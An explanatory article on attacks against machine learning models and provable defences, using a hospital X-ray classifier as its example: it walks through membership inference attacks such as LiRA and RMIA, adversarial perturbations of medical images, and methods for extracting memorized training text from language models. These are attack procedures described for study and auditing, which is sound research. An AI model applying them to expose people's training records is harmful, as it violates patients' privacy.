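# Differential privacy against training-data attacks, and randomized smoothing against adversarial examples

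## The two attacks and the idea of a certificate

Differential privacy and randomized smoothing are two methods for proving limits on what an attacker can do to a machine learning model. Differential privacy is a property of training that limits how much the finished model can reveal about any one record in its training data. Randomized smoothing is a way of using a trained model that limits what an attacker can achieve by making small changes to the model's input. Researchers developed the two for different problems, but both add random noise, and their proofs have a similar structure.

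Dwork and colleagues defined differential privacy in 2006, and Abadi and colleagues adapted it to neural network training in 2016. Research on adversarial examples began around 2013, when two groups independently found that tiny, deliberate changes to an input could make a neural network misclassify it. Robustness proofs based on randomized smoothing followed in 2019. *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) calls both guarantees "future-proof" because they also hold against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

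### How a classifier learns and predicts

A classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for each possible class. These class probabilities add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. The probabilities need not match real frequencies, and neural networks often give a class 99% when they are right much less often than that.

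Training sets the model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on one example. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. This loss is about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, then takes a small step the opposite way. It repeats this many times over the training data. Inference is the use of the finished model on new inputs, with the weights fixed.

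Both attacks use the loss. Training lowers the loss on the training examples in particular, so an unusually low loss on a record suggests that the record was among them. An attacker who wants a wrong prediction can compute gradients as in training, but keep the weights fixed and change the pixels to increase the loss.

### Two attackers at one hospital

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on chest X-rays of patients from its lung clinic and offers it as an online service. A user uploads an X-ray and receives probabilities for classes such as healthy, pneumonia and COVID-19.

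The first attacker has a copy of one person's X-ray and wants to know whether the hospital trained on it. This is membership inference. The answer alone can be sensitive, since being in the training data may imply a diagnosis. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease. A more ambitious attacker tries to recover the record itself. With generative models, which produce text or images, this can mean getting the model to output its training data, an attack called extraction.

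Membership inference is a particular concern for hospitals because their cohorts are often small. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, notes that models trained on small cohorts tend to memorize more of their data. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* reports a patient-by-patient audit of diagnostic models in which attacks succeeded almost perfectly on some individuals, even where the success rate over all records was close to that of random guessing. Patients from underrepresented groups were disproportionately exposed.

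The second attacker ignores the training data and slightly alters an X-ray before the classifier receives it, so that the classifier returns the wrong class. A radiologist would not notice the change. The altered image is an adversarial example. One possible motive is fraud. Eniolade, drawing on earlier work by Finlayson and colleagues, describes a perturbed scan that automated screening fails to flag, and an insurance claim that is approved because a model scored the risk too low.

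Such alterations are easy to produce in the laboratory. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) shows chest X-rays misdiagnosed because of perturbations of strength 0.021, which the eye cannot detect. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports misclassification rates of up to 75% from visually imperceptible changes to CT images. The second study used images of a phantom, a test object that stands in for a patient, and its model helps tune scanner settings, so the 75% figure does not apply directly to diagnosis.

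The table sets out the two threat models, that is, the assumptions about what each attacker wants, sees and can do.

| | Attack on the training data | Attack on the input |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learn whether a record was in the training data, or recover the record | Make the model misclassify an input |
| Time of attack | After training, against the finished model | After training, at inference |
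| What the attacker may see | Predicted classes only, class probabilities, or the weights | Predicted classes only, class probabilities, or the weights |
| What the attacker may change | Nothing in the data or the model; the attacker only chooses queries | The input, up to a stated size of change |

An attacker with full knowledge of the model is a white-box attacker, and one who can only send queries and read the answers is a black-box attacker. Black-box access is the more realistic assumption for the hospital's online service, but researchers also study the white-box case because a defence that holds there also holds against anyone who knows less. Keeping the weights secret adds little safety because, according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods can find adversarial examples, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also poison the training data or steal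 the model through repeated queries, but the two threat models here don't cover those attacks.

### Why defences fail, and what a proof adds

The hospital could test a defence against known attacks and deploy it if the attacks fail. This is called an empirical defence, and such defences have a poor record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) circumvented seven of nine defences against adversarial examples that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year. Many of these defences had only made the gradient useless to an attacker. The adversarial examples still existed, and attacks that worked around the broken gradient found them.

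The obvious remedy is to test each defence with adaptive attacks, which are built with full knowledge of that defence. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with such a test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from the main conferences, most of them already tested this way by their inventors, and circumvented all of them. The attacks needed no new techniques. The inventors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, or had maximized a quantity that did not track whether the attack succeeded.

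Defences of training data have also proved weaker than they first appeared. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-examined five empirical defences against membership inference. They adapted the attack to each defence and measured the attack's success on planted records that resembled the most vulnerable ones in the data. They found about ten times as much leakage as the standard evaluation had indicated.

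This history calls for caution about newer claims. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a detector for manipulated radiology images that disturbs each image and compares the predictions. It reports unusually high detection rates and counts the inability to craft an adaptive attack among the method's strengths. That may be right, but most of the thirteen defences also had the same kind of evidence, a failed attack by their own inventors.

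A defense has to stop every attack, including future ones, because an attacker needs only one that works. More testing cannot show that a defense does this, because a test covers only the attacks that somebody thought to run.

A certificate is a proven bound on what any attack within a stated threat model can achieve. For the hospital's second attacker, it might guarantee that changing a particular X-ray by less than a given amount cannot alter the prediction. A cleverer algorithm would not help the attacker, because the proof covers every altered image within that limit, however the attacker finds it.

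The certificate gives no protection outside its threat model. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) criticize how researchers present these guarantees. They point out that the usual size limits are unlikely to cover a rotated or shifted image. Rotating an X-ray by a few degrees changes many pixels by a lot but does not change its meaning. Real attackers may well prefer such crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which the attackers cropped, masked or blurred images and did not use optimization.

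A certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is correct. Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives the same class a probability of 0.75 for every possible input. Every input would receive a certificate, but the classifier would be worthless. If somebody manipulates an image after it leaves the scanner, the manipulated image can still receive a valid certificate for the wrong class, because the proof establishes only that the prediction is stable around the image the classifier received.

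### Error rates, distances and the normal distribution

A membership inference attack labels a record as a member, meaning it was in the training data, or a non-member. The attack's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members it labels as members, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it labels as members. An attacker who guesses at random has equal rates.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for TPR and FPR. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members of the hospital's training data, and the attack flags 100 of the members (a TPR of 1%) and 10 of the non-members (an FPR of 0.1%). Its accuracy is 50.45%, barely better than random guessing, yet 100 of the 110 patients it flags are members. Many researchers therefore report the TPR at a low FPR such as 0.1%.

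Even this measure can miss a serious leak. Aerni and colleagues construct an absurd training procedure that publishes whether one person was in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else. Its measured leakage is close to zero when averaged over a large dataset, although that person has no privacy. A guarantee meant to protect each patient therefore has to hold for the worst-off record.

For the attack on inputs, one needs a measure of how large a change is. Write the change as a list of numbers δ₁, …, δ_d, one for each of the image's d pixels. (These δ's are unrelated to the δ in differential privacy.) Two measures, or norms, are in common use:

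- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²).
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any one pixel.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of the same change can differ greatly. Take a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and change every pixel by 0.02. The ℓ∞ norm of the change is 0.02. The ℓ2 norm is 0.02 × 224, or 4.48, because 224 is the square root of the number of pixels. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives 1 in both norms. A certificate in one norm can therefore cover large changes of one kind but only very small changes of another, so a certified size means little unless the reader knows which norm it uses.

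The last tool is the normal distribution, the bell curve that describes the noise in both methods. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1.645) is about 0.95. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to z, so Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.645. Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

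Together the two functions show how much a shift can alter a probability when noise partly hides it. Suppose a noisy quantity exceeds some threshold with probability p, the noise has standard deviation σ, and somebody moves the quantity towards the threshold by a distance a. The new probability is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − a/σ).

With p = 0.95, σ = 1 and a = 1, this comes to about 0.74. With twice the noise, the same shift lowers the probability only to about 0.87. More noise makes the shift harder to detect, but it also hides more of the information the model needs to be accurate.

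### The common form of the two guarantees

Suppose the hospital trains its model twice, once with a particular patient's X-ray and once without it. Differentially private training is random, so each version of the data produces a distribution of possible models. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one record barely changes this distribution. An attacker who examines the finished model therefore learns little about whether the X-ray was used, and the TPR of any membership test can exceed its FPR only by a limited amount. Aerni and colleagues stress that this bound holds for every dataset and target record, which an average over patients cannot show.

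At inference, a smoothed classifier makes many noisy copies of an X-ray and returns the class that the original classifier predicts most often for them. A small change to the X-ray shifts the distribution of noisy copies only a little. If one class led by a clear margin before the change, the prediction stays the same.

Both methods limit how much a small change to a record or an input can shift a probability. One of the first smoothing certificates, by Lecuyer and colleagues in 2019, used the mathematics of differential privacy, with pixels in place of records.

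Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, so it protects every record, and the hospital can state the bound before it collects any X-rays. A smoothing certificate covers only one input, so the hospital has to compute a new one for each image. It does this by sampling noisy copies of the image, so the certificate holds only with high probability. For some images, the leading class has too small a margin to get any certificate.

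## How membership inference tests whether a record was in the training data

The hospital's first attacker holds a copy of one X-ray and wants to know whether the classifier trained on it. Researchers compare methods for answering this with a fixed procedure, the membership game. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define it roughly like this:

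1. A challenger draws a training set from a population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a new record from the same population that is not in the training set.
3. The attacker receives the record and its correct label, but doesn't learn how the coin landed.
4. The attacker may query the model and draw more records from the population, and then guesses "member" or "non-member".

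Members and non-members come from the same population, so on average they differ only in their effect on the model. The attacker's access to other records matters because, in the stronger attacks, the attacker uses them to train additional models.

The game leaves out one kind of inference that people may also regard as a privacy violation. Suppose the hospital's classifier shows that a certain faint shadow usually means pneumonia. Anyone can then infer that a patient with that shadow probably has pneumonia, even if the patient never visited the hospital. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that no useful model can prevent this, because the model's purpose is to find such patterns. Membership inference concerns only what a model reveals about its training records beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

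### A single threshold on the loss

The simplest attack comes from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), by Yeom and colleagues. The attacker queries the model with the record, computes the loss, and guesses "member" if the loss is below a threshold. This takes one query and no extra training.

Carlini and colleagues tested an attack that guesses an image was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. They trained a classifier on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The attack guessed correctly 60% of the time, against 50% for random guessing, but it could not reliably identify members. Only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were members, though the attack should have been most reliable there. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. At a false positive rate (FPR) of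 0.1%, the attack found no members.

The attack fails because some records are easier to classify than others. A sharp photograph of a ship gets a low loss from any decent model, whether or not the model trained on it. An odd photograph gets a high loss from a model that never trained on it, and perhaps a middling loss from one that did. A single threshold therefore confuses easy non-members with hard members. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that the strength of most attacks of this kind is in recognizing non-members, which is of little use to someone who wants to show that a patient's record was in the training data.

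### Shadow models

Statisticians had already studied how to detect one person's presence in a pool of medical data. Shokri and colleagues brought the problem to machine learning, with a more elaborate attack than the loss threshold. Their attacker trains several "shadow models" that imitate the target model. The attacker chooses each shadow model's training data and so knows which records are members. The attacker labels the shadow models' outputs "in" or "out" accordingly and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. Finally, the attacker applies this classifier to the target model's output on the record in question.

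"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" tested the attack on models that the researchers had trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services, without knowing which algorithms the companies used. With training sets of 10,000 retail purchase records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's. It was still 90% against Google's models when the attacker had no real data and trained the shadow models on synthetic records, which the attacker found by searching for inputs that the target classified with high confidence. On hospital discharge records from Texas, the attack's accuracy exceeded 70%.

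*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* reports that the plain loss threshold was surprisingly close in accuracy to the shadow-model attack. Shokri and colleagues trained a separate attack classifier for each class, but each classifier applied the same rule to every record in its class, so it could still mistake an easy-to-classify X-ray of a healthy lung for a training record.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

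An attacker can correct for difficulty by comparing the target model's output on a record with the outputs of other models on that same record. Aerni and colleagues note that calibrating the threshold to each record in this way makes membership inference much stronger. The best-known attack of this kind is the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced. Against the hospital it would go as follows:

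1. The attacker gathers chest X-rays similar to the hospital's and trains many reference models, half of them with the target X-ray in the training data and half without it.
2. The attacker queries each reference model with the target X-ray and notes p, the probability of the correct class. The score is the logit of p, log(p/(1 − p)).
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores of the models that trained on the X-ray and another to the scores of those that did not. Each distribution needs only a mean and a variance.
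4. The attacker queries the hospital's model with the X-ray and computes the same score.
5. The attacker divides the density of the first distribution at that score by the density of the second. A ratio above a chosen threshold counts as "member", and a higher threshold gives a lower FPR.

The logit helps because it spreads out probabilities close to 1. The probabilities 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than 0.01, but their logits are about 4.6 and 6.9. The logits also follow a normal distribution more closely than the raw probabilities do.

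The attacker can reuse the same reference models for different targets. If every reference model trains on a random half of a common pool, each record in the pool is in the training data of about half the models. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained 256 models this way, with each record in the training data of exactly 128.

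Suppose the scores for one X-ray have mean 4 among the models that trained on it and mean 2 among the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. These means correspond to probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.88 for the correct class. The hospital's model returns 0.989, a score of 4.5. The ratio is

exp(−(4.5 − 4)²/2) / exp(−(4.5 − 2)²/2) = e³ ≈ 20.

A score of 4.5 is therefore about 20 times as likely if the hospital trained on this X-ray as if it did not.

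LiRA's use of a ratio is based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which states that among all tests with a given FPR, the one with the highest true positive rate (TPR) puts a threshold on the likelihood ratio. The lemma's ratio is between two distributions over entire trained models, which nobody can compute, so Carlini and colleagues replaced the model with a single number, its loss on the record, and assumed a normal distribution. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* points out that the test may lose power if the real scores are not normal. LiRA is therefore a strong attack but not provably the strongest, and its failure against a model does not limit what other attacks could do, whereas differential privacy limits the TPR of any attack.

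In the original experiments, LiRA found about ten times as many members at low FPRs as earlier attacks did. When Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment, LiRA identified 10.3% of the members at an FPR of 0.1%. An attack that used a single threshold for all records identified 0.1%, the same as random guessing.

LiRA needs a lot of computation to be this strong. Jebreel and Sánchez took about 29 hours to train their 256 reference models, while one target model took about 7 minutes. A version of LiRA that needs less computation uses only models that did not train on the record and checks whether the target model's score is unusually high compared with theirs. It found 3.3% of the members in the same test.

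Another way to save computation is to compare the record with other records. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) does this with the robust membership inference attack (RMIA). The attacker divides the probability that the target model gives the record by the average probability from a few reference models, then does the same for many other records from the population. The membership score is the share of those other records whose ratio is lower than the target record's by a set margin. These comparisons provide some of the calibration that LiRA gets from many models, so RMIA can work with only one or two reference models.

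Which attack works better depends on how many reference models the attacker can train. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, compared the two on a language model and found that RMIA did better with 4 reference models and LiRA with 64. RMIA also performs poorly at very low FPRs. Its score is a fraction of the comparison records, so 10,000 records allow only about 10,000 distinct scores, which is too few to separate the most exposed members from the rest. Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, replace the count with an average of log-ratios, which can take any value. They report better results than RMIA on tabular, image and text data, with far fewer comparison records.

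### From a likelihood ratio to a probability

The probability that the X-ray is a member depends on both the ratio and how common members are among the people the attacker might test. A ratio of 20 therefore does not by itself mean that the probability is 20 in 21.

Suppose the attacker has X-rays of 10,000 people from the region, and the hospital trained on 100 of them. Before the attacker tests anyone, the odds that a given person is a member are 1 to 99. A ratio of 20 raises the odds to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. If the attacker already knew that half of the people were members, the same ratio would give a probability of about 95%. An employer who knows that somebody went to the lung clinic starts with much better odds than a stranger who tests the whole region.

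The same arithmetic applies to an attack as a whole. If a share π of the candidates are members, the attack's precision, meaning the share of flagged records that really are members, is

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

For simplicity, we assume that every record has the two score distributions from the example. The most accurate threshold is then 3, halfway between the two means. It gives a TPR of 84% and an FPR of 16%, so the attack is right 84% of the time on equal numbers of members and non-members. But if 1% of the records are members, its precision is only about 5%. In the hospital's region, it would flag about 84 of the 100 members and about 1,570 people whose X-rays the hospital never used.

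A threshold of about 5.1 lowers the FPR to 0.1% and the TPR to about 14%, and raises the precision to about 58%. The attacker finds only 14 of the members but wrongly flags about 10 people instead of 1,570. Average accuracy can therefore also overstate an attack, because at 84% accuracy the attacker still had no good reason to believe any single accusation.

### Language models

LiRA needs many reference models, and training even one large language model is expensive. So for years researchers tested language models with weaker attacks that need no reference models, and some studies reported high success. To learn how well a strong attack would do, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters (weights), and each was trained on a random half of a pool of up to 100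 million examples of web text.

Their main measure is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

Hayes and colleagues trained language models for one epoch (a single pass through the data), as is typical. They followed a common rule for the amount of data, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Under these conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size, even with 128 reference models. Larger models were not consistently more exposed. The highest AUC, 0.699, came from a model with 85 million parameters, and the lowest, 0.547, from one with 489 million. However, when the researchers enlarged the model and kept the amount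 of data fixed, the TPR rose.

Repeating training data also made the attack more successful. Against a model with 44 million parameters, its AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full training set. When the same architecture trained on half of the data twice, for the same total amount of training, the AUC rose to 0.744. With a larger model, ten passes over the same data raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797.

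The AUC, like accuracy, is an average, so a value below 0.7 doesn't rule out serious leaks for a few records. A higher AUC also doesn't necessarily mean more confident identifications. In the two-pass experiment, the TPR at very low FPRs was lower after the second pass than after the first.

Hayes and colleagues also examined the 1,000 records with the highest LiRA membership scores for a model with 140 million parameters, in a test where half of the candidates were members. Of these 1,000 records, 713 were members. This is clearly better than chance, but weak evidence for a claim about any particular text. Longer records and those used late in training were easier to identify. Many individual verdicts changed when the researchers changed only the random seed, which sets the order of the training data.

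The models in these experiments are small by current standards, so the exact values may not carry over to commercial systems. The study shows that omitting reference models weakened earlier attacks, but that even with them, attacks are far from reliable at identifying training records under ordinary training conditions.

Some weaker attacks on language models reached AUCs of around 0.8, which Hayes and colleagues attribute to how researchers chose non-members. Researchers rarely know exactly what a large model trained on, so some treated texts written before its training data ended as members and later texts as non-members. Newer texts mention new events, products and people, so a program could have scored well by recognizing recent texts, without querying the model. Such tests break the membership game's rule that members and non-members come from the same population. In tests that followed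 the rule, the same kinds of attack often did little better than guessing.

### The dispute over how much LiRA reveals

In 2026, Jebreel and Sánchez extended the argument to LiRA itself and to the image classifiers on which it had done best. They argue that earlier tests exaggerated the threat by using badly trained models and giving the attacker unrealistic advantages. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with models trained in three ways. The baseline followed the original LiRA study. The second version used standard techniques against overfitting, which is when a model fits its training records much better than new ones. These techniques include random changes to the training images and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The third version added transfer learning, starting from weights already trained on a large public image collection.

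| Training | Test accuracy | Test loss divided by training loss | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Precision with 10% members | Precision with 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| With techniques against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| With transfer learning as well | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

The baseline model was 93.6% accurate on new images, but its average loss on them was 71 times its loss on the training images. LiRA exploits this gap. In this case, better training protected the model by closing most of the gap, and also made it slightly more accurate. Across 41 configurations, Jebreel and Sánchez found that LiRA's success rose with the ratio between the two losses, which a developer can compute without running any attack.

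The precision figures in the table come from a stricter test with a target FPR of 0.001%. Earlier evaluations set the threshold from the target model's scores on records whose membership the evaluator already knew. An outside attacker can't do that and has to set the threshold from the reference models. Jebreel and Sánchez found that such thresholds transferred poorly to well-trained models. With the techniques against overfitting, the actual FPR averaged 0.033%, 33 times the target, and varied widely between models. Precision also varied, and some cases were much better or much worse than the averages in the table.

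They also trained the full set of models twelve times, changing only the random seed, and compared which records LiRA flagged at the 0.001% target. Of the 4,833 records it flagged in at least one run, it flagged only 367 (7.6%) in all twelve. The ranking of records by vulnerability was much steadier, with an average rank correlation of about 0.83 between runs. Most records that dropped out of the top group in another run fell just below the cut-off. Jebreel and Sánchez conclude that auditors should use LiRA to rank records and not rely on a single run to identify a small set of vulnerable ones.

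A companion review draws a broader conclusion. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, list five conditions that an attack must meet before they count it as a real threat:

- The training data must be such that membership reveals something sensitive and new.
- The target model must not be overfitted.
- The target model must be accurate enough that somebody would deploy it.
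- The attack must reach a precision of at least 95% when 10% of the candidates are members.
- The attack must not need unreasonable amounts of computation.

They find that none of the leading attacks meets all five on realistic data and models. In their view, developers who use these attacks to measure privacy will overestimate the risk and give up accuracy for defences they may not need, such as differential privacy.

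Some of these conditions are open to challenge. A precision of 95% is a sensible standard for a public accusation, but an insurer looking for applicants to investigate might be satisfied with 70%. Jebreel and Sánchez acknowledge that moderate precision can still point an attacker to people worth a closer look. The review also treats an attack as disproportionate if it takes as much computation as training the target model. LiRA always fails this test, but 29 hours of computing is not a great obstacle for an attacker with a strong motive. The condition on the data partly concerns whether an attacker can infer an unknown attribute, such as a diagnosis, from membership, but for the hospital's lung clinic, membership itself may already be the sensitive information.

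*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates an attack mode from an audit mode. In attack mode, an outsider has to set everything up without knowing which records are members. In audit mode, the tester knows the true membership of every record and uses it to tune the attack, because the aim is to measure the worst leakage the attack can reveal. The thresholds that Jebreel and Sánchez call unrealistic are therefore legitimate in an audit. The hospital knows its own training data and has good reason to use that knowledge when it tests its model before release.

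Auditors also care most about the most exposed record. Carlini and colleagues count an attack as successful if it reliably exposes even a few people in a sensitive dataset. Aerni and colleagues' re-examination of defences and the patient-by-patient audit of medical models support this view, since both found serious leaks that the usual averages had hidden. A low true positive rate over all of CIFAR-10 can't rule out such leaks.

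The low overlap between runs gives patients limited reassurance, because the hospital deploys one particular model. If that model exposes a patient, it doesn't help the patient that a retrained version would have exposed somebody else. Jebreel and Sánchez acknowledge that the instability does not show that a fixed, deployed model is safe. But the instability is a reason for the hospital not to run LiRA once, delete the records it flags and consider the rest protected.

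The two sides' measurements are compatible. Good training greatly reduces what an outsider can learn about most records, as Jebreel and Sánchez show convincingly for standard image collections. They did not test a small medical cohort, and they warn that techniques against overfitting may not be enough when data are scarce or some classes are rare. A hospital that trains a model on a few hundred patients with an uncommon lung disease would face both problems.

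## How training text and images are extracted from a model

An extraction attacker has only part of a record, or none of it, and tries to get the rest from the model, whereas a membership attacker already has a copy. Suppose the hospital trains a language model on its doctors' letters to draft new ones. If an attacker types the opening of a real letter and the model continues with that patient's diagnosis, the attacker has extracted part of that record.

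### Why a model repeats its training data

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the software picks one. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly with length. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.3, the continuation has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶, which is too low for it to appear in practice. For a 50-token continuation to appear once in a thousand attempts, its tokens' probabilities must average about 0.87 (geometric mean).

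Training lowers the loss on the training text, which raises the probability of each token in it. Most of what the model learns this way, such as grammar or medical vocabulary, also helps with other text. But it learns some passages word for word, and given the beginning of one, it assigns a probability close to 1 to nearly every following token. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorization from extraction, which people often confuse. Training data is memorized if anyone can reconstruct it by examining the model in any way, and extracted if it appears in the model's output.

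In 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2. They generated text, checked it by hand and identified about 600 memorized examples from 40 gigabytes of training data, according to *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). Two studies from 2023, one by Somepalli and colleagues and one by another team led by Carlini, found that diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, can also reproduce their training data. An attacker can prompt these models with a caption, instead of the first half of a training example as with text, and look for outputs that nearly match a training image. Two images rarely agree in every pixel, so the tester has to decide how close they must be to count as a match.

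### The standard test

For text, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, describe the usual test as follows:

1. The tester takes a passage of 100 tokens from the training data.
2. The tester splits it into a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens each.
3. The tester prompts the model with the prefix and lets it continue, usually with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step.
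4. If the next 50 tokens match the suffix exactly, the passage counts as extractable.

Fifty tokens are about 38 words. This test requires the training data, so it is closer to a developer's audit than to an outsider's attack. It also finds far more memorized text. The 600 examples from GPT-2 made up about 0.00000015% of that model's training data. Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, with passages from its own training data and found that it had memorized at least 1% of that data. The two models differ in size and training data, but much of the gap comes from the tester knowing which passages to try.

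The same study measured what makes a passage extractable, using GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and about 500,000 passages from their training data. The researchers deliberately included many passages that occur hundreds of times, so the extraction percentages are much higher than they would be for typical training text, and the trends are more informative.

Models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data. The share of passages that could be extracted rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies, up to about 900 copies. Removing duplicates before training therefore helps, but some passages with only a few copies could still be extracted.

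Larger models also memorized more, with a tenfold increase in size raising the extractable share by 19 percentage points. Larger models are better at predicting any text, but that alone does not explain the trend. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different collection of web text, and the success rate of these models did not grow with size. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and most of GPT-2's successes were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

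Longer prompts also made extraction easier. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450. Somebody who has the first page of one of the hospital's letters may therefore extract text that they couldn't with only the first line. A test that uses short prompts can miss much of what a model has memorized.

### Sampling more than once

Greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Most commercial services pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, and users can repeat a prompt. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the yes-or-no result with a probability of extraction.

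Let p be the probability that the model produces the exact suffix in one attempt. The probability that it fails in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the suffix appears at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 1%, 69 attempts give an even chance of seeing the suffix, and about 300 give a 95% chance. The tester can calculate p without generating any samples by running the full passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the suffix tokens. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not offer.

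Greedy decoding can miss a likely suffix. In one example, the correct token was the most probable one for the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but only the second most probable at the 37th. Greedy decoding chose the most probable token there, and its output then diverged from the training text. With random sampling, the model produced the whole suffix with a probability of 16.2%, so a user would need about six attempts on average to extract it.

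Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia, another family of language models, on 10,000 emails from its training data. They sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. This limits how much can be extracted, because a suffix that contains a token outside the top 40 can never be generated, however often the user asks.

| Model size | Extractable with greedy decoding | Extractable with unlimited sampling |
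|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion parameters | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| 12 billion parameters | 3.07% | 16.07% |

Greedy decoding can also overstate what users will see. With the smaller model, a user needed more than 17 attempts per email before the share of emails with a 50% chance of extraction matched the greedy rate. The choice of measure can even change which model appears safer. Pythia with 1 billion parameters had a higher greedy rate than a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion, but a lower rate under repeated sampling.

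A suffix that appears once in a hundred attempts can still be a serious leak. An attacker who gets 100 different phone numbers from the hospital's model can call them to find the right one. The attacker may have no such way to check a diagnosis, and would then have to guess which of the model's answers is true.

### Near copies

An exact-match test counts a passage with one altered comma as a failure. Including near copies is difficult because there are so many. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than 10¹² variants that differ from it in at most two tokens. A tester could generate many samples and count the near copies among them, but if the near copies have a total probability of 0.001, a reliable estimate requires about 100,000 samples per passage.

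In March 2026, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, published a cheaper method. It keeps a short list of promising continuations and extends them together:

1. The program starts from the prefix and keeps up to 20 partial continuations at a time.
2. It extends each one by each of its 40 most probable next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates.
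3. It keeps the 20 most probable candidates and repeats the extension until they are 50 tokens long. After the last extension it keeps all 800.
4. It selects the continuations that differ from the true suffix by at most five insertions, deletions or substitutions of tokens, and adds up their probabilities.

The sum is a lower bound on the probability that the model produces a near copy, because the program computes the exact probability of each continuation on the list but may miss others. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 ordinary samples. A list this short is usually enough because a continuation with a probability of at least 0.001 can depart from the most probable token on at most 9 of its 50 steps, so near copies of memorized text tend to stay on the list.

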